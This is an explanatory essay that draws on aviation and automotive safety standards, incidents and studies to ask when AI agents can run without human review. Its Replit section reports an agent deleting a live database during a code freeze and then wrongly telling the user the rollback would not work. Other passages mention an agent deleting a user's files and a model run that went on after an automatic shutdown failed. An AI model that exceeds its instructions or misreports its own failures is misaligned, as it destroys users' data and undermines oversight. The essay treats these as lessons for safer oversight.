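None of the levels has a failure probability attached. "Level A" means that the developers did the most demanding set of checks, not that tests have shown the code fails less than once in a billion hours. This is a weakness, since careful developers can still miss an error. The FAA partly compensates by expecting manufacturers to verify that the design stops any fault the checks miss from spreading through the aircraft.

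### Asking an AI model to meet 10^-9

Aviation's 10^-9 limit applies to a failure condition of the whole aircraft, so a part such as an AI model may fail far more often if other safeguards prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a model issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and an independent monitor fails to block one in a million of those commands. Together they would let a dangerous command through once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer would have to support both rates and show that the model and monitor fail independently.

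The number also suits hardware better than AI models. A model that no longer changes after training resembles software, because every copy has the same errors. Aviation would normally give such a component a development assurance level, but the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains that existing software guidance is inadequate here because a neural network may have thousands of weights set by training, and no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement. A list of the ways the component could fail may also be incomplete, because its abnormal behaviour may be impossible to identify in advance.

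An AI model therefore fits neither of aviation's usual methods. It has no wear-out rate that engineers can look up, and they cannot explain its internal workings line by line. The FAA proposes stress-testing the component extensively, then testing it further in the complete system and aircraft.

The FAA is also working with NASA on a more general approach, in which the developer argues that a system has three properties: intent (its specified behaviour is what people need), correctness (it behaves as specified) and innocuity (anything else in it does no unacceptable harm). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A developer can test whether a model does what it should, but has no complete list of the other things it might do.

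Manufacturers can make the problem easier by limiting what the component can affect. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its software may be complex, but it can fail only by giving a false alert, giving misleading information or ceasing to predict windshear. If an AI model could only raise or withhold such an alert, the severity of its failures would be similarly easy to assess, even if nobody understood its weights. Severity is far harder to assess for an agent that can run any command on a company's computers.

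The British method of deriving a limit is more useful for agents than the limit itself. Suppose a company's staff make one seriously harmful payment in every 10,000, and the company decides that an agent may do so at most a tenth as often, or 10^-5 per payment. If the company identifies 20 ways the agent could make such a payment and splits the limit equally among them, each gets a limit of 5 × 10^-7, or one in two million.

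The company's answer uses a unit of exposure that suits the work, and it doesn't depend on flight hours or airliners. But it does depend on the list of 20 being complete, which it may not be for an agent with open-ended tasks.

### Where approval of machine learning stands

Machine learning has already influenced aircraft equipment. According to the FAA, the latest standards for collision avoidance, called ACAS X, replaced algorithms that engineers designed around particular scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. Regulators face the harder question of how to approve learned components in general, especially where an error could be catastrophic.

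In its roadmap, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI because they specify what equipment must achieve rather than how engineers must build it. There is no accepted way yet to show that a learned component complies, so the FAA and each manufacturer work out criteria for the individual project in a document called an issue paper.

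The FAA suggests that manufacturers first use AI for functions whose failure would be minor, then move to more critical functions as they gain experience. It also sees small drones as a good place to learn. It says that Level D, which normally corresponds to minor effects, may be enough for a system that could cause a small drone to lose control. Loss of control on an airliner would be far more serious. The required rigour therefore depends on what an error could do in a particular use. The same approach would be sensible for a model that drafts emails for one company and sends payments for another.

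Each new version of a learned component must go through safety assurance before it enters service, which limits how often the developer can update it. An agent built on a model that its supplier updates every few weeks would be difficult to run under this rule. Learning AI, which changes while it operates, is harder still because nobody can assess each version, and the FAA treats it as a research topic.

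In 2024 the FAA estimated that regulators might have common methods for highly critical learned AI in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

EASA divides AI into levels by the role of the human user. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Level 3 is therefore the most relevant to removing a supervisor, and EASA has left it until last.

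On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning and prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, to apply this generic framework to the rules of each part of aviation.

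EASA turned to Level 3 in June 2026, in a draft of its technical guidance called Proposed Issue 03. The draft explores operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) stated that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. It asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how far people rely on the AI. An AI tool may need no formal qualification if the organisation using it checks all of its output fully and independently, but it does need qualification if the organisation relies on unchecked output in safety-related work. An airline could apply this rule directly to a software agent that prepares maintenance records.

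The industry is also writing a standard for machine learning to fill a gap in the existing standards. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlined what such a standard would need. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

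## What must the machine do when it fails and nobody is watching?

A maximum failure rate limits how often a machine breaks down, but the harm from each breakdown depends on what the machine does next. A driverless car can usually stop, but an aircraft a few seconds from the runway cannot, so its landing system may have to finish the landing with a broken part. Whether a software agent can stop or has to continue depends on what it is doing when it fails.

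### Landing an aircraft in fog

In 1945 Britain merged two research teams into the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, which set out to land aircraft automatically. Its main difficulty, according to Ferrier's *Blind Faith* (2024), was that buildings near the runway reflected the radio beams that guided aircraft down, making the beams inaccurate below about 200 feet.

The unit's solution was to have the autopilot follow the beams only to about 200 feet, then hold the aircraft's speed and angle steady. At 70 feet the system began to reduce power and raise the nose, and just before touchdown it removed any correction for crosswind. The unit demonstrated this on a small transport aircraft in 1950.

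American regulators were slower to give up manual landing. In 1961 the FAA was developing a cockpit screen that would show the outline of the runway while the pilot flew the aircraft down. The British unit had considered and rejected the same idea because it would give the pilot much more work and only limited information. The FAA sent an aircraft to Britain for three months of trials, which convinced the agency that the automatic system was safe, although it kept working on its own idea for some time.

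The early British system had a single channel, meaning one set of equipment with no backup. An air force could accept that risk for its own crews. On an airliner, one broken part could have killed everyone on board, so civil use required backup channels despite the extra cost and complexity.

Smiths Industries built a three-channel automatic landing system for the Trident, a British airliner. The system compared the channels with each other. If one failed, the system disconnected it and the other two completed the landing. In 1965 a Trident flying from Paris to London made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger service.

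Airlines did not want to wait until automatic landing was good enough for zero visibility, so regulators approved it in steps. They set a series of heights by which the pilot had to see the runway, and approved lower heights as accuracy improved. The British requirements were still technical notes and working drafts in 1968. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, attributes this to the regulator's reluctance to invent arbitrary rules for something so new.

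The early landings were safe but sometimes hard. In the 1970s inspectors found fatigue cracks in the wings of some Tridents, and the airline scrapped those aircraft. The damage had built up over many landings that looked successful, so a count of crashes would have missed it.

### Fail-passive and fail-operational systems

The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* distinguishes two ways for a landing system to fail safely. In May 2026 it replaced the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999), which covered landings in the poorest visibility.

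When a **fail-passive** system fails, it disconnects and leaves the aircraft flying steadily, without pushing it significantly off its path. The pilot then takes over. A **fail-operational** system can complete the landing after any single component fails.

The number of channels helps explain the difference. If two channels disagree, the system can detect that something is wrong but may not be able to tell which channel is right, so the safe response is to disconnect. With three channels, it can disconnect the one that disagrees and continue on the other two.

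A fail-operational system also has an **alert height**, often around 200 feet. If a redundant part fails above that height, the pilots abandon the approach and climb away (a go-around). If it fails below, the landing continues. Below the alert height, the FAA requires the system to suppress the alert for a lost backup, because the system can still land the aircraft and the warning could only distract the crew.

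How often a landing system may fail depends on how much the landing relies on it. With a fail-passive system, a fault should force a go-around from below 100 feet in fewer than about one approach in 1,000. With a fail-operational system, the chance of losing the whole system below 200 feet must be no more than one in ten million if the pilots receive a warning, and no more than one in a billion if they don't.

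Suppose one channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and the aircraft takes 20 seconds to descend the last 200 feet. The chance that the channel fails in those 20 seconds is:

10^-4 × 20/3600 ≈ 5.6 × 10^-7 per landing

This is more than five times the limit of one in ten million. If the aircraft has three channels and needs two of them to agree, the system is lost only when two fail:

3 × (5.6 × 10^-7)^2 ≈ 9 × 10^-13 per landing

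That is less than one in a trillion if all three channels are working at 200 feet and fail independently. In practice, a shared cause such as a loss of power is probably the greater danger.

Even a fail-operational system does not show that an aircraft could do without pilots, because the FAA still requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the pilot can disconnect the system after a total failure and either land safely or go around. The extra channels make it very unlikely that the pilot will have to do this in fog with only seconds to act.

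### How accurate a landing must be

A landing system can also miss the right part of the runway even when nothing is broken, for example in a strong crosswind. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) sets two limits for each kind of bad landing. The first applies on average across the winds, weights and other conditions expected in service, and the FAA uses the same figures. The second applies when one condition is at its worst and the rest vary normally.

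| Outcome | Average limit per landing | Limit with one condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touches down before a point 200 ft along the runway | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Touches down too far along the runway | 10^-6 (beyond 2,700 ft) | 10^-5 (beyond 3,000 ft) |
| Outer wheels land more than 70 ft from the centreline of a 150 ft wide runway | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Landing load exceeds the structural limit | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
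| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10^-7 | 10^-6 |

These limits are looser than one in a billion partly because they include a margin. When an aircraft's outer wheels are 70 feet from the centreline, five feet of runway remain beyond them.

The second column prevents a manufacturer from using thousands of landings in calm air to mask poor performance in strong winds. A company could test an agent the same way by holding one condition at its worst, such as a badly scanned invoice or a customer who gives contradictory instructions.

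Manufacturers estimate these probabilities by simulation and typically fly about 100 real landings to check that the simulation is accurate.

The FAA is far more tolerant of a landing system that gives up than of one that lands badly. In flight tests, up to 5% of approaches may end in a go-around because the system failed or performed poorly. But the system may land too short only once in a million landings. An agent that often declines tasks but almost never does them wrongly could likewise be fit to work alone, even with an unimpressive success rate.

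### An emergency system that conscious pilots used

Garmin's Emergency Autoland is a system that lands a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with one button, and it can also start automatically, for instance after a loss of cabin pressure. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Garmin first obtained approval for it in 2020.

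The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that regulators let Garmin meet a lower reliability standard than the one for airliner systems. That standard requires double or triple redundancy in autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, which Garmin thought would make its system too expensive for small aircraft. Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, argued that an aircraft without a working pilot has little chance of landing safely anyway. Regulators in the United States and Europe generally agreed, but neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

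This is a sound reason for a lower reliability threshold. If almost everyone aboard would otherwise die, a system that failed once in 100 landings would still save most of them. But the argument holds only if the pilot is unable to fly.

Autoland's first real use did not fit that assumption. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically, broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. The pilots, who had put on their oxygen masks, were conscious throughout and decided to leave the system on.

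Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, defended the decision, saying the situation was complex, the pilots were ready to take over, and a pilot may break any rule as far as an emergency requires. The aircraft's flight manual restricts the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Some pilots praised the crew and others condemned them, and the FAA opened an investigation.

The employer's argument may justify the crew's decision, but it doesn't show that the system is reliable enough for crews who can fly. This landing was safer in one respect than the kind Garmin had planned for, because two pilots could have taken over. But Garmin had designed the controls mainly for frightened passengers. The pilots could talk only on the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled the automatic landing. The system also cannot perform a go-around, which the flight manual did not mention.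 A pilot who expected it to climb away from a blocked runway could have waited too long to intervene.

The Air Current concluded that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for a crash, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system. That would have been unfair. A manufacturer that expects a person to be the fallback has to tell that person what the machine cannot do.

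Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of ordinary flights, intends to meet the existing landing standards in full. A company that uses agents should also distinguish between routine work and emergencies when no person is available. An agent that restarts failed servers at 3 a.m., when no engineer answers the phone, need only be better than no response, but at noon, when an engineer is available, the company should compare the agent with the engineer.

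### Why stopping a car is not always safe

A car has an easier task than an aircraft because it can end its journey early. When a Level 4 car cannot continue, it must bring itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition.

The car must first detect that something is wrong, then determine what it can still do. If one camera is dirty, it may be able to drive back to its depot using its other sensors. If its main steering motor fails, a backup may get it to the side of the road. If it can no longer detect traffic in the next lane, braking in its own lane may be the best remaining option.

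At 65 miles an hour a car travels nearly 1,000 feet in ten seconds, so even a short manoeuvre after a failure requires it to sense, steer and brake. Some of its systems therefore have to be fail-operational, like those of an airliner, but only until the car stops.

A stopped car can still be dangerous. Another driver may hit it from behind on a motorway, and passengers who get out may step into traffic. A car that stops outside a fire station can delay an ambulance or a fire engine. Many cars stopping at once can block junctions, as driverless taxis did during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025.

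Pulling over can be worse than stopping in place. If a car has just hit something it cannot identify, a person may be underneath, and moving could injure them further. Designers therefore cannot choose one safe response for every fault. An operator that counts only crashes will also miss the harm caused by stopped cars, so it should record where and for how long its cars stop, and assign each stop a severity class.

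### Pausing, asking, rolling back and halting

An agent that pauses stops issuing commands and keeps a record of what it has done. This is usually safe if it is drafting a report, because the draft won't change during the pause. It is less safe if the facts can change in that time. An agent that counts a shop's stock, pauses for eight hours and then accepts orders based on the old count may sell goods that are no longer there. It needs to check the facts again before it continues.

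When an agent pauses to ask a question, the designer has to decide what happens if nobody replies. If the question is whether to pay an unfamiliar account, the agent should not pay without an answer. But waiting can also do harm. If an agent asks at 2 a.m. whether to renew a domain name that expires at 3 a.m., the company's website may go down before anyone wakes up. The company should decide in advance what the agent may do when a deadline arrives and nobody has answered.

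Rolling back restores a saved earlier state, so it requires a copy from before the mistake, preferably one the agent cannot change or delete. It also removes good work done since the copy was made. If an agent damages a shop's database at noon and the last copy dates from 9 a.m., restoring it could erase three hours of customers' orders.

Halting means that someone or something outside the agent stops it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes halting as one layer of protection alongside isolated test environments and monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

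Thirty-five seconds is fast for a person, but an agent that issues one command a second could issue 35 more in that time. The figure also leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. In September 2026 an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed after a monitoring alert, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until a person stopped it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

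Stopping by default is sensible for research, where an interruption mostly wastes time and computing power. But stopping can do damage when an agent is halfway through a job on a live system. If an agent halts after paying a supplier but before marking the invoice as paid, the next agent may pay it again. One remedy is to give each invoice its own payment reference, so that the bank rejects a second payment with the same reference.

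Within a single system, a database can group several changes into a **transaction**, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops partway through, the database discards any changes already made in that transaction. This makes a sudden halt safe, but a company's database usually cannot include a bank transfer or an email in the same transaction.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a news report collected in the AI Incident Database's *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* (2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway.

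The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion. He tried, and later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduced. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation said the rollback feature covered database changes.

The recovery worked because the saved copy survived the agent's mistake. A less persistent user might have believed the agent's account of the damage and given up, leaving that copy unused. Because an agent that has just failed is a poor source of information about its own failure, a separate program should report what changed and which copies exist. In aviation, the FAA similarly requires that a landing system almost never fail to detect and report a fault that would prevent a safe landing or go-around.

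Lemkin's instruction not to change anything was also a weak safeguard, because the agent could still delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that the company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most valuable change, because it prevents an agent working on a test version from reaching customers' data, even if it ignores its instructions.

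At about the same time, Google's Gemini CLI agent also deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out, a case Jack Vanlightly discusses in an essay on what happens after an AI goes wrong. Neither case is enough to estimate a failure rate, but both show that a company should arrange for recovery before it lets an agent delete anything.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A rollback works only on systems the company controls. It can restore a customer's record but cannot undo an email the customer has already read. A later correction or refund request may reduce the harm, but its success depends on other people. A bank may recover a mistaken payment if the money is still in the recipient's account. Whoever read a leaked password still knows it, although the company can replace it.

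Companies can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. An email system can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. A payment system can collect an agent's payments and release them once a day, after a separate check. A database can hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it. These delays help only if a person or an independent program looks for mistakes before the time runs out.

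Where a delay is impossible, the agent should finish its checks before it acts. Aviation's alert height is a useful model. An agent that is moving customer records to a new database, and will then erase the old one, can abandon the copying at any point without losing anything, just as an aircraft above its alert height can go around. Before it erases the old records, it should confirm that the new copy is complete, a backup exists and the new database works. If any check fails, it should stop and keep the old records.

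### When an agent can stop and when it has to finish

When an agent's work can wait and its unfinished changes affect nobody else, the agent is like a car that can stop. Examples include writing code in a separate copy of the project, researching a question and preparing a payment for approval. A fail-passive design is enough for such work, so the agent may give up fairly often, as long as it stops cleanly and leaves an accurate record for whoever takes over.

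A software agent resembles a landing aircraft when stopping would cause serious harm. This condition can last a few seconds, as when an agent has switched off one payment system and not yet switched on its replacement. It can also last as long as the agent runs. For example, if an agent adds servers whenever an online shop gets busy, halting it during a sale could bring down the shop.

For this work, a company needs a second way to finish the job or keep the service running. In the shop's case, a simple conventional program could hold the number of servers at a safe level until an engineer arrives. A second copy of the same agent would be a weaker backup, because whatever made the first copy fail might also make the second fail.

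It is often easier to redesign the task so that the agent can stop. The company could keep the old payment system running until the new one has worked for a week, so that the agent can safely give up at a point where it would otherwise have to succeed. Aircraft designers do not have this option, because every flight has to end with a landing.

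## How good a safeguard is the person being removed?

Before a company stops checking an agent's work, it needs to know how many of the agent's errors its staff catch. The fair comparison is between the agent alone and the agent with a real supervisor, who is sometimes tired, busy or distracted and misses errors.

### What a reviewer is worth

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of tasks, and a reviewer who sees every result catches 70% of those errors. In 10,000 tasks the agent makes 100 serious errors, the reviewer stops 70 of them, and 30 get through. Removing the reviewer therefore raises the rate of harmful errors from 0.3% to 1%. In general:

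rate with review = agent's error rate × (1 − reviewer's catch rate)

The effect of removing the reviewer depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Errors that get through in 10,000 tasks | Increase if the reviewer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 70% | 30 | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |

The agent would have to cut its own error rate to 0.3% to work alone as safely as it did with the 70% reviewer, and to 0.01% to work alone as safely as it did with the 99% reviewer.

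Removing a reviewer who catches only a small share of an agent's errors makes little difference, but that is no evidence that the agent is safe. If the reviewer catches 10% of errors, 90 out of every 100 already reach customers, and the company should ask whether the agent should be doing this work at all.

An average catch rate can also hide how few of the worst errors a reviewer catches. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are wrong amounts, which are easy to spot, and 20 are payments to a fraudster's account. A reviewer who catches 68 of the wrong amounts and two of the fraudulent payments still has a catch rate of 70%. Without the reviewer, the number of wrong amounts that get through would rise from 12 to 80, but the number of fraudulent payments would rise only from 18 to 20.

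Reviewers also introduce errors. If the reviewer who catches 70% of errors wrongly changes one correct result in 500, that adds about 20 errors to the 30 that get through. Removing the reviewer then doubles the error rate instead of more than tripling it.

### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed industrial plants that engineers automate while leaving a person to deal with whatever goes wrong. Citing experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

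Taking over is also hard. Operators who no longer control the plant by hand lose the skill, which they need most when the plant is behaving strangely. They also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who must act within seconds cannot do.

Her most troubling point is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the person watching it has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. This applies directly to an agent that writes code its reviewer could not have written.

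In a review also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch (2017) found that engineers still had not resolved these problems, despite decades of research and many accident investigations.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if the automated driving failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

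The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second to allow for false alarms and to give the operator time to act. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash altogether.

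The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had spent nearly a third of the 19-minute trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time.

Uber had removed other protections. It had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because Volvo's radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

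The supervised test car was therefore worse at emergency braking, in some respects, than an ordinary Volvo. Engineers who count on a person to catch failures may leave out automatic protections they would build into a machine working alone. So a company should compare its supervised system with a version built to run unattended, rather than simply take the person out of the existing one.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The consultancy Visual Expert found this surprising because the NTSB also accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. Streaming a television show goes well beyond a lapse of attention, but the objection is still reasonable. A company that employs many test operators should expect some of them to look away, and Uber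 had the means to find out who did.

According to research the NTSB reviewed, people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. This effect, called **automation complacency**, can cancel out an improvement in the machine. Suppose the agent in the earlier example now makes serious errors in 0.5% of tasks instead of 1%. If its reviewer relaxes and catches 30% of them instead of 70%, harmful errors rise from 0.3% to 0.35% of tasks.

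Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car and a four-hour limit on time in the driver's seat. A new camera system alerted the operator and reported to a supervisor whenever the operator looked away for several seconds. These measures are more realistic than a rule against phones because they allow for predictable lapses in attention.

### When a manufacturer may count on the crew

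Aviation regulators let manufacturers rely on people only for actions that people can reasonably be expected to get right. Under the FAA's guidance on system safety, a manufacturer may count a pilot's response to a failure as a safeguard if the response doesn't jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks or demand exceptional skill or strength. The manufacturer has to consider what information the pilots will have, how complicated the action is and how quickly they must respond. The assumption that pilots will respond correctly must fit experience in service and acceptable human factors evaluations, and the flight manual must describe the action.

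The FAA does not quantify crew error, so an aircraft's fault tree does not include a catch rate such as 70%. In effect, the calculation assumes the crew will perform a qualifying action correctly. That is generous, and the FAA also tells manufacturers to consider the effects of relying too much on the crew.

Uber's arrangement would probably not have met these conditions. The operator had to monitor both the road and the system, and sometimes look away to record notes on a tablet. Taking those notes had previously been a second person's job. By the time the car detected the emergency, she had 1.2 seconds to respond.

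Many approvals of agents' actions would fail as safeguards simply because the reviewer has too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code the file contains. A company that wants to count this approval as a safeguard should at least show the reviewer which files the command will change or delete.

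Companies that use agents have an advantage over aircraft manufacturers in that they can measure how many errors a reviewer misses, since one reviewer may check thousands of similar results a year. They therefore have less excuse for assuming that the reviewer will always be right.

### Flying with one pilot awake

Large airliners must have two pilots. Airbus and Dassault asked European regulators to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, with two in the cockpit for take-off and landing, according to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*. Their proposal would have barred pilots with medical conditions or too little experience from flying alone. At the time, EASA was considering limited solo flying from as early as 2027.

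EASA then commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether one pilot could fly as safely as two for up to two and a half hours while the other slept. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate this.

Besides sharing the work, a second pilot can notice that the other is sweating, has changed colour or is making illogical inputs, and can ask what is wrong. The researchers found that existing detection equipment was slower and less accurate than a colleague. A program that looks for illogical inputs also has little to analyse during a long cruise that requires no inputs. The researchers found no technology or procedure that fully replaces two pilots checking each other's actions.

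A sleeping pilot is also slow to take over. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers ran two simulator experiments, one in an Airbus A320 and one in an A350. Their trial procedure barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions for the first 15 minutes. Most participants in the experiments on system failures struggled to follow this rule, and several called a fixed recovery time unrealistic. Crews also reported trouble working as a team again after an interrupted rest.

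The experiments did not show that sleep inertia made crews perform worse when a rest was cut short. That is mildly reassuring, but few pilots took part in the sleep study, and a small experiment can easily miss an effect that matters in a rare emergency. The researchers also pointed out that healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, and a solo pilot could not leave the seat. If the need became urgent, one pilot would be unavailable while the other was still waking up.

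The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that further systems, new procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot. The researchers could not refute this because the manufacturers had not given them details of some of those systems. EASA therefore concluded that the evidence is missing, which doesn't prove that solo cruising is dangerous. The lack of evidence is still a good reason to keep the second pilot, because the manufacturers want the change and are best placed to supply the evidence. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

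Unions want regulators to drop the idea entirely. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a pilots' campaign against it, and ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes a union leader calling the proposal cost-cutting. The study predicted no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

Removing a person can also go wrong after approval if operators ignore the conditions. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets alone. The exemption covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The FAA cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). By October the head of the FAA supported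 looking for another way to allow single-pilot flying (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

### How well people check agents

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. There is much less evidence on how many errors those people catch.

The clearest evidence on human approval is that 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. If reviewers caught dangerous commands at that rate, an agent that issued one in 1% of tasks would still have one approved in about 0.86% of tasks. Engineers protecting their own company's systems may be more careful than paid testers, so the figure is more a warning than an estimate for any particular workplace.

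Developers' own accounts suggest that the problem is not isolated. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These developers could evidently review carefully, but they did so for the code and not for the commands the agent ran while writing it. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

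Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. The survey data don't show why. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

The number of approval requests is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do. Some users turned approvals off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company should not take it as a sign of growing trust.

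Reviewing finished work ought to be easier, since a reviewer can spend an afternoon on a decision that a test driver has to make in seconds. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant worked under three conditions, in which the agent produced correct code, code with a defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks and heart activity.

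Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect but were still highly confident. Many examined the code but ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some found evidence of the defect and misread it. Giving reviewers more time is therefore not enough unless they also think of a test that the faulty code would fail.

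*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some working developers take a similar shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. If the agent's code has already passed those tests, a reviewer who relies on them may catch almost none of the remaining errors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people should supervise agents' work as it happens. Live supervision could catch a harmful command that leaves no trace in the result. But it requires somebody to watch a system that is usually right, a job Bainbridge considered humanly impossible. This is another reason to save people's attention for a few consequential actions.

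### When review fails silently

A careless approval looks the same in a company's records as a careful one, and a failing reviewer can make the agent look better. In the first example, the reviewer rejected 70 results in 10,000. If the same reviewer gets tired and catches only 20% of errors, rejections fall to 20. A manager could conclude that the agent has improved, even though its error rate has not changed and the errors getting through have risen from 30 to 80. Counts of how often people intervene are ambiguous for the same reason.

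This matters most when the company decides whether to remove the reviewer. Few rejections could mean that the agent no longer needs checking or, equally, that nobody has been checking it. The company therefore has to measure separately what share of the agent's errors the reviewer catches.

A company can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the agent's results and counting how many they find, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. The company must ensure that no planted error can take effect. It should also keep the errors rare and tell reviewers about the practice, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raises its failure rate.

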